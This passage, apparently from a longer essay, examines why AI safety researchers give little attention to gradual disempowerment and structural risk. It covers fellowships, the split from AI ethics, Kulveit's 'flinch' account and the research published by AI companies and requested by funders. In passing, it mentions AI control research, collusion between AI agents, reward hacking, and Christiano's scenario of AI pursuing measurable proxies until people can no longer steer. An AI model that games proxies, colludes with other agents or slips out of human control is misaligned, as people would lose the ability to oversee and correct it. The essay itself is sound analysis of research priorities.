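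On the podcast Overthink's *Episode 101*, Ahmed said that the team began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker tied to the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund supported many effective altruist and longtermist projects before it dissolved that year. Starting there was a good way to find people with links to those movements, but it was likely to miss others, such as a robustness researcher at a university who had never heard of them. The study examines institutions and practices, and it can explain how beliefs spread, but it doesn't measure what share of alignment researchers hold them.

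Ahmed also described a common reading list that included *Superintelligence*, William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. All three discuss humanity's long-term prospects. A newcomer who starts with them will probably learn to ask which events could end those prospects before learning how institutions such as tax authorities work.

Ahmed is a critic of the movement. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she calls its ideas niche and says that policymakers should listen to experts on the social aspects of AI at least as much as to technical experts. Her description could still be accurate, and no one disputes that the forums, prizes and grants exist. However, the study is about how the community sustains itself, which doesn't by itself show that this culture caused the neglect of structural risk. The 17 experts McLean interviewed also disagreed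 about takeover more than the word "monoculture" suggests. According to Princeton CITP, Ahmed's team also studied the work practices of alignment researchers, which bears more directly on how they choose their problems.

### Who enters the field?

Ahmed's team noticed, without taking a count, that people drawn to AI safety had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. This fits the kind of work the field does. Someone with a mathematics degree can start on interpretability within weeks, but would need much longer to learn how civil services change.

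The field built many of its own institutions outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers thereby avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. At a university, for example, a computer scientist can walk across campus and ask a political scientist whether an idea about governments makes sense.

Fellowships now train many of the field's newcomers. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that each cohort places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists research streams in subjects such as interpretability, control (limiting the harm an AI can do even if it is misaligned), evaluations, governance and cybersecurity. The programme reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

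Selection favours technical skill. An analysis of MATS admissions across three cohorts found that coding test scores predicted fairly well who got in. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time. The scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings, although any relation is harder to detect because only people who got in were rated. Interpretability mentors gave mathematics a lot of weight.

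Mentorship tends to reproduce the field as it is. If the mix of mentors matched the 2025 headcount, about four of the 100 would work near structural risk, and they would train about four of the 120 fellows. Those fellows would later become mentors in about the same proportion, unless someone deliberately recruited more.

Some programmes are becoming broader. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) offered more than 80 projects in autumn 2025, more than 30 of them on AI policy. For spring 2026 it had more than 130 projects, and its invitation to mentors listed gradual disempowerment as an accepted subject. MATS added tracks in biosecurity and field-building for autumn 2026. These changes are better evidence of openness to structural risk than of work on it, because a policy project can be about weapons or company audits, and the invitation doesn't show how many mentors chose gradual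 disempowerment.

### The split from AI ethics

Many of the people who study how AI affects institutions belong to a different field, AI ethics, which covers bias, privacy, misinformation and other harms from existing systems. Ahmed gave the example of Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which examines algorithms that help decide who receives welfare or housing. Eubanks shows how social forces shape what the algorithms do, which is a structural question, though a much smaller one than the fate of civilization.

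According to Roytburg and Miller, when an AI system causes harm, safety researchers often look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look at the social system that produced and used the AI. Critics of AI safety say it diverts money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Engineers may find calls for justice or inclusion too vague to build into a model, which is much like the complaint that structural problems are vague.

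Relations between the AI safety and AI ethics communities have often been bad. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in 2022 that the two "despise each other", a remark Häggström considers exaggerated but partly true. Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from ethicists. He also cites early evidence that attention to AI safety doesn't reduce attention to AI ethics. One analysis found that interest in AI ethics rose in 2023 after two open letters about extreme risks. In an experiment, people who had first read about safety concerns became more supportive of work on ethical problems. Häggström says his sympathies are with the safety side, and he calls this evidence inconclusive.

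Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between safety and ethics research by co-authorship, which they considered a less noisy sign of collaboration than citations. Across 6,442 safety or ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. Safety specialists did 73.5% of their collaborating with one another, and ethics specialists 68.2%. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields.

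The overall figure is higher than the figure for either group of specialists, so it presumably also counts pairs of authors who both publish on both subjects. Of the 4,564 people with at least two papers, 51% had published on both. The study leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much alignment research first appears, and its safety category includes computer security. It shows that specialists mostly keep to their own side, but that many other researchers work on both.

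*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in methods after surveying 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewing 17. The 32 technical respondents collaborated across disciplines less than the governance or sociotechnical researchers did. For urgent and serious risks, sociotechnical researchers rated studies with human participants about 0.74 points more useful than other methods. Technical researchers also rated them more useful, but by about 0.42 points. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, which may have made the gap look smaller than it is.

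One technical interviewee wanted a set of indicators of human disempowerment. Another, a doctoral student with sociotechnical interests, had an adviser who cared about improving benchmarks and reaching human-level AI. The student planned to include the questions that seemed important in a thesis that looked like ordinary AI research.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit neatly into either field, because many people who study present harms find it too speculative and many who study misaligned machines find it too institutional. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, warn that issues can be overlooked in this way when one side works on fairness, the other works on alignment, and nobody asks how the two interact.

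The researchers compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found that the two groups had become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers were moving towards ethics. AI writing tools may explain part of the recent change by making everyone's prose more alike. One of the researchers also labelled every paper by the risks mentioned in its title and abstract. Among safety papers about failures of monitoring, "accumulative systemic risks" was one of the most frequent labels, alongside the lack of interpretability. Collusion between AI agents appeared almost entirely in safety papers. Some of the safety papers came from policy groups such as RAND, so these results don't contradict the low headcount among technical researchers. They show that the wider field discusses risks that build up slowly.

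### Structural worries from inside the field

Several of the early accounts of structural risk came from insiders, which suggests that the field's origins did not prevent its members from seeing it. Allan Dafoe co-wrote the 2019 essay on structural risk while leading a governance centre at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded. Critch had been a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute before he wrote ARCHES with David Krueger, an alignment researcher.

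Half of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a catastrophe without a decisive moment. In it, machine learning makes people much better at pursuing whatever they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and does less for what they actually want, such as fewer crimes. The gap widens as AI takes over more of the economy and government, until people can no longer steer them. Christiano still saw this as a failure of alignment, though it doesn't require a single machine or a sudden coup.

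*Gradual Disempowerment* also came from within the field. David Duvenaud, one of its co-authors, had led a team at Anthropic that tested models for dangerous behaviour. He and his co-authors published in the same places as their critics and argued with them in comment threads.

By 2019, technical researchers could therefore have learned about structural risk from people they knew and respected. The field's history can help explain why there were few mentors, tools and jobs for anyone who wanted to work on it. It explains less well why researchers who had read these arguments and could have changed subject did not.

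## Are researchers avoiding the subject, or have they judged it and moved on?

Some researchers have studied the argument about gradual disempowerment and rejected it. Many more have probably never looked at it closely, because they have little time and most sweeping theories about AI are wrong. Kulveit suspects that avoidance and career incentives also play a part. Incentives seem to affect what companies publish and what funders ask for, but there is little direct evidence that people are avoiding the subject.

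### What Kulveit noticed

In February 2025, soon after *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, Kulveit described a year and a half of conversations on the subject. Able people who don't underestimate AI and who readily discuss other existential risks had responded to this one in ways he found odd and surprisingly consistent.

Kulveit called one response the "flinch". The listener doesn't exactly disagree, but their attention shifts to something more comfortable, often a kind of AI risk they already know. For example, a researcher might nod along while he explains how AI could make human labour less valuable, but not go on to consider how this would affect the state or culture. They would rather discuss the economic model, and whether machines will really outdo people at every job, including massage.

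Other listeners treated the argument as one they had heard before. They told Kulveit that he was describing a world with many powerful AI systems, or retelling Christiano's account of AI that seeks influence. He saw similar patterns when people shifted the problem between the economy, the state and culture, or left it to future AI.

Kulveit also thought that AI companies had little to gain from their researchers engaging deeply with the argument. In his view, people had founded these companies because they worried about power and technical risk, and their plans for a good outcome relied on influencing the technology. He thought it was unclear whether the companies had much leverage over a slow loss of human influence. His example was *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Kulveit was glad that it offered a positive vision, but found it detailed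 about progress in biology and very vague about what happens when the economy no longer needs people.

Outside the companies, people have built careers, grants and professional networks around particular ways of thinking about AI risk. Someone who has spent years learning to interpret neural networks has a reason to prefer problems that need this skill. Academics may struggle to get grants for projects that cross several disciplines. Kulveit saw this as a small illustration of his own theory that institutions keep themselves going by shaping what people think about. He said he wasn't accusing individual researchers of bad choices.

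He presented the account as subjective and said his co-authors had not endorsed it, although they had sometimes noticed similar patterns. He ended by admitting that he didn't know what was going on, but the reactions somewhat reminded him of other cases in which money, power or an ideology had distorted people's thinking.

This is useful testimony but weak evidence about causes. A listener who keeps returning to the economic model may think it is the weakest step, and much of the argument does fail if machines don't outdo people at nearly everything. Comparing the argument to a known story can also be reasonable. Half of Christiano's 2019 essay describes a slow loss of control that is quite close to Kulveit's. In 2021, Kosoy and Christiano similarly called Critch's production web ordinary misalignment, and they defended that view at length.

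### A simpler explanation

One reader told Kulveit that he was wrong to psychoanalyse people. The reader said that most people hear a short summary, think it's wrong, and don't trust the author enough to spend time on the details. The reader had done the same, stopping after the executive summary because the scenario seemed unlikely. They expected AI to progress faster, power to be more concentrated, and alignment to be hard whatever the goal, and they doubted that society would keep roughly its present structure through these changes. They called these reasons shallow and weakly held, and accepted that stopping might have been a mistake. But they argued that even if Kulveit was right about the risk, ordinary differences in expectations were enough to explain why people lost interest.

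Kulveit answered that most people ignore most arguments most of the time, and that he was describing people who did engage, but in peculiar ways. He added that the patterns seemed specific to the online community where he was writing. As a counterexample, another reader described a fairly senior acquaintance at a large technology company whose job now depended on AI. The acquaintance had sent this reader a link to the paper with a message suggesting that everyone was in deep trouble. This is only one anecdote, but a career in AI had not made this person avoid the subject.

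Another commenter attributed the neglect to the effort needed to understand a new theory. Lots of people online have a big-picture theory of what AI will do to civilization, the commenter argued, and most of this work is bad, so people who expect a new theory to be useless dismiss it quickly. The commenter predicted that making the arguments 50% better would win few extra readers, while a strong recommendation from someone prestigious would convince many.

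Someone objected that the paper's introduction is easy to follow and takes no more than ten minutes to read. The commenter replied that ten minutes is a lot for someone who may see 100 fairly interesting links in a day. They had also spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and hadn't found it trivial, despite knowing its authors and much of the related work.

People read selectively because judging everything would take too long. Ten minutes on each of 100 links would take nearly 17 hours. Suppose one big-picture theory in 50 is both correct and important, and each takes half an hour to judge. A reader would then need 25 hours, on average, to find a good one. If a trusted colleague's recommendation raised the odds to one in five, the average would fall to two and a half hours. (Both odds are invented.) So it makes sense for each reader to wait for a recommendation. But if everyone waits, nobody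 makes the first one, and a correct argument can go unexamined for years.

Kulveit's argument also resembles earlier ones that turned out to be wrong. People have often warned that machines would leave workers with nothing to do, usually because they assumed that there is only a fixed amount of work to go round, which economists call the "lump of labour" fallacy. A busy reader may assume that Kulveit is making the same mistake, so he has to explain why this time is different before he can discuss the state and culture.

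Researchers who agree with a paper may still not work on the problem. Another commenter thought that authors worry too much about critics who haven't read them, because most of those critics would be too busy to do anything even if they read the paper and liked it. This commenter admitted to having strongly supported many ideas and never mentioned them again, and suggested telling a particular kind of reader why they should drop their current work, perhaps with a cost-benefit estimate. Douglas offered to comment on ten short project plans and received only seven, which fits this explanation.

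### What would distinguish avoidance from triage?

Triage here means deciding quickly which arguments deserve attention. Avoidance and triage both explain why someone stops reading after the summary, but they lead us to expect different things in other situations:

| Situation | If people are avoiding the subject | If people are short of time |
|---|---|---|
| Someone respected endorses the argument | Little changes | More people read it |
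| A researcher reads the whole paper | Their attention still slides elsewhere | They agree or raise specific objections |
| An equally broad argument threatens nobody's career | People receive it more warmly | People neglect it just as much |

What we know about close readers mostly suggests that they considered the subject and chose other priorities. Greenblatt, Davidson and Byrnes all addressed the central question of whether people with aligned AI could still lose power. Another critic, who wrote a very detailed comment on the essay by Kulveit and colleagues, thought it might be better to work directly on the conditions the essay relied on than to try something more "systemic". But people who publish long criticisms are the least likely to be avoiding a subject, so their responses are weak evidence about other researchers.

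Broad arguments that threaten nobody's job also seem to get little attention. The commenter who never followed up on ideas had seen many good ideas disappear soon after someone proposed them. Wei Dai has a list of problems that he has tried, with mixed success, to get others to notice.

The evidence on endorsement is less clear. SPAR listed gradual disempowerment among its subjects some months after the paper appeared at ICML, so endorsement may have helped. But AI also became much more capable over the same period, which could have made the argument more convincing without any endorsement.

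To help settle this, researchers could send the same two-page summary to several hundred alignment researchers. A random third of the copies would include a respected colleague's recommendation, and another third would explain how the recipient's skills would be useful on the problem. If the recommendation persuaded many more people to read the full paper, that would support the triage explanation. If the note about skills worked better, career incentives would look more important.

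### Do AI companies have a plan for afterwards?

In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Duvenaud said he had asked people at major AI companies what plan they had beyond solving alignment and avoiding a race, and had not found one. Greenblatt partly agreed, but doubted that such planning would be useful.

Greenblatt's doubt suggests an explanation other than avoidance. Staff may think that nobody can usefully plan for a world after alignment without knowing what the systems will be able to do or who will control them. But AI companies do plan for other uncertain situations. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan is largely about systems that did not yet exist. The plan also explains why it leaves out structural risks, so in this case at least, people at a leading company considered the subject and decided not to cover it.

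### What do AI companies publish?

If employers discourage work on structural risk, they should publish little of it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It classified 31 as work on better use of human feedback and 19 as work on mechanistic interpretability. None was mainly about risks from interactions between AI systems.

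Delaney and colleagues also considered what a company stands to gain from each kind of research. If one company's AI causes an accident, everyone knows whom to blame, so the company has a reputation to protect. If several companies' systems interact badly, the blame is unclear, and regulators may find it hard to write effective rules. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to a slow structural harm, such as a decade of falling wages, which nobody could trace to one company's model.

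The count of zero is misleading, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge. They included a paper only if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked there, and they found some papers by searching titles for particular words. Their method missed DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of tests for how groups of agents behave. DeepMind also had a team for game theory and multi-agent research. Amodei and Dafoe both sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit that supports research in this area.

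Research on controlling untrusted AI systems also scored zero, although it is entirely about misalignment, so a zero in this study is not a sign that companies were avoiding structural questions in particular. The study also excluded work on the wider settings in which AI operates, and much structural research would fall into that category.

A larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), compared companies with universities, which have no AI product to protect. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. With the help of an AI model, the researchers classified 1,178 of them as safety or reliability research. They also searched titles and abstracts for words such as "misinformation" or "hospital", which are connected with risks that appear once people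 are using a product. If a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution received a share of the credit.

By this measure, 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with such risks. The percentages refer to all generative AI papers, not just those on safety. Dividing the counts for each topic by each group's total output gives a more detailed picture:

| Topic | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
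|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 4 | 4 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 4 | 5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Some of this fits the idea that incentives shape research. Relative to their output, companies wrote twice as much as universities about accuracy, and customers notice when a chatbot invents facts. Universities wrote nearly three times as much as companies about misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customer. But companies wrote about as much as universities on audits and persuasion, though both topics could embarrass the companies. Several of the company figures come from fewer than ten papers.

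The overall difference of two percentage points is also small. If commercial incentives were the main cause of the neglect, we would expect university researchers to have done much more of this work. They may not have done so partly because they lack data. Companies have detailed records of how people use their products but rarely share them, partly because the records might help someone sue them.

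Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy centred on existential risk. They make a reasonable case, but counting papers cannot show why anyone wrote them. Their search terms also didn't cover mass unemployment, concentrated power or the loss of political influence, so the study is only indirect evidence about structural risk.

Companies sometimes publish research that is awkward for them. By March 2025 Anthropic was reporting on how Claude was used across the economy. A later study by Sharma and colleagues, on disempowering conversations, was also unflattering to Claude. A company that wanted to keep its staff away from structural risk would probably not have published that study.

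### What do funders ask for?

Funders' calls for proposals are useful evidence because they list the subjects researchers can expect to be paid to study. In 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large foundation, offered about $40 million for technical safety research over five months. Its call for proposals, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, listed 21 research areas. The foundation said its main worry was AI developing goals that conflict with those of its developers and users, and it warned applicants that they might have to connect their proposals to this worry.

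None of the 21 areas was about competition between companies, the health of institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. A structural project might have qualified as conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI. But Open Philanthropy set a high bar for conceptual work, and advised applicants considering several areas to choose a different one.

It also acknowledged that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", and did not claim that these were the most important areas. Funders have a good reason to stay with what their evaluators understand, because they might otherwise pay for bad research. But the researchers they fund will train students and advise on later grants, so familiar subjects tend to stay familiar, even if no one is avoiding the others.

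The same funder also pays for work on social questions, under other headings. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, invited projects to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. In June 2026, Coefficient Giving offered another $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). It wanted policy and research, not new AI tools for health. A machine-learning researcher who reads only the technical call wouldn't learn about this funding.

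A funder's stated scope can be narrower than the work it supports. The British government's Alignment Project asks for ways to reduce risks from misaligned AI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*. But one of its grants went to a team that includes the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. The institute says the team will study how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences, and how to design institutions and rules around AI systems already in use.

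By 2026 structural questions had begun to appear in calls for technical research. *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, an agenda from the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences, is still mostly about misalignment, but it also asks how groups of AI agents might drift under competition, lose cooperative habits or become stuck in a bad state that none of them can leave. It also cites *Gradual Disempowerment* and asks how to preserve human agency instead of replacing it. It suggests measuring how much better people perform when they work with an AI.

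The programme still excludes policy and governance, and its standards favour questions that researchers can test. Schmidt Sciences offers grants that can reach $5 million or more, and lists vague methods such as "we will explore" among the common reasons for rejection. It also wants applicants to explain what they would learn if the project failed. A study of how well people and AI work together can easily meet these requirements, but they would be much harder to meet for a study of whether an automated state would still respond to its citizens.

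The best counterexample to the claim that companies avoid structural questions is a funding call that Google DeepMind announced in June 2026. *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) offered up to $10 million, with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google.org and ARIA, a British government research agency. The call invited outside researchers to build realistic test environments, study how networks of agents fail, test the systems that agents use to identify and trust each other, and develop ways to monitor large populations of agents. The company said that it had spent the past decade on individual models, and that most safety tests still examine models in isolation.

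The $10 million call offers grants of up to $300,000 or $1 million over two years, according to Technion's *Schmidt Sciences* (2026). It lists ARCHES, Critch and Krueger's 2020 report, among the earlier work it builds on. Google DeepMind left structural risks out of its own plan in April 2025, but 14 months later it was helping to pay others to study some of them.

Delaney and colleagues partly foresaw this in 2024. They expected multi-agent safety to become more relevant as companies built AI that acts by itself, though they didn't expect the companies' incentives to change much. A company that wants to sell millions of agents has good reason to find out whether they will together crash a market, but less reason to ask whether the agents' owners will still need employees, a question the call doesn't include.

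These changes suggest that incentives matter more than psychological avoidance. Funders were willing to consider structural questions once someone had framed them as technical problems, and companies became interested when the questions affected their products. If people were avoiding the whole subject, they would probably have avoided the better-defined version too.

### Three tests for a reason

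People who set structural risk aside usually give a reason, and the same reason can be a considered judgment or a habit. Three questions help to tell which it is:

1. Would the person apply the reason to their own field?
2. Would some evidence change their mind?
3. Have they met the strongest version of the argument?

A researcher may dismiss structural risk because nobody can run experiments on a whole society. They are applying a principle if they also distrust alignment research that can't be tested on superintelligent AI, but if they make an exception for the work they already do, the dismissal is probably a habit.

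Davidson decided to leave gradual disempowerment for later. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he wrote that he would spend no more time on the subject than the couple of days he had already given it.

He does well on the first question. His main reason for waiting was that people could watch the problem develop, and he judged AI takeovers and coups by the same standard. He also expects AI to do much of the remaining alignment work, so he doesn't recommend delegating only the problems that interest other people.

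The second question is harder to answer because the most relevant evidence is still years away. But Davidson's argument depends on facts that could turn out differently. It would be much weaker if political leaders used AI that flattered them, or if aligned systems were too expensive to compete. His own scenario about flattering AI had already raised some doubts for him, which suggests he was open to changing his mind.

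Davidson judged the subject and moved on. On the third question, he did more than most critics. He read the paper, tried to make the best case for the other side and discussed his objections with its authors. He praised their argument about culture, and thought the paper was a good way to see how competition contributes to misalignment and power concentration. He spent only two days on a question about the future of civilization, but few arguments of this kind get even that much attention from a sceptic.

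The reader who stopped after the executive summary would fail the third question, but had openly described the reasons as shallow. Failing it shows that the person's opinion is untested, not that they are avoiding the subject. Nobody has time to study the best version of every argument. An untested opinion is more serious when the person holding it decides which grants to award or which projects a team can take on, because other researchers then inherit it.

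People who worry about structural risk should face the same questions. Their papers, grants and reputations also depend on their subject, and a critic could accuse them of flinching from difficult technical work. If they treated every objection as avoidance, no reply could count against them. Kulveit didn't go that far, since he admitted he might have misread the situation. Anyone who accuses others of flinching should be able to say in advance what would count as proper engagement, and Greenblatt's and Davidson's replies surely would.
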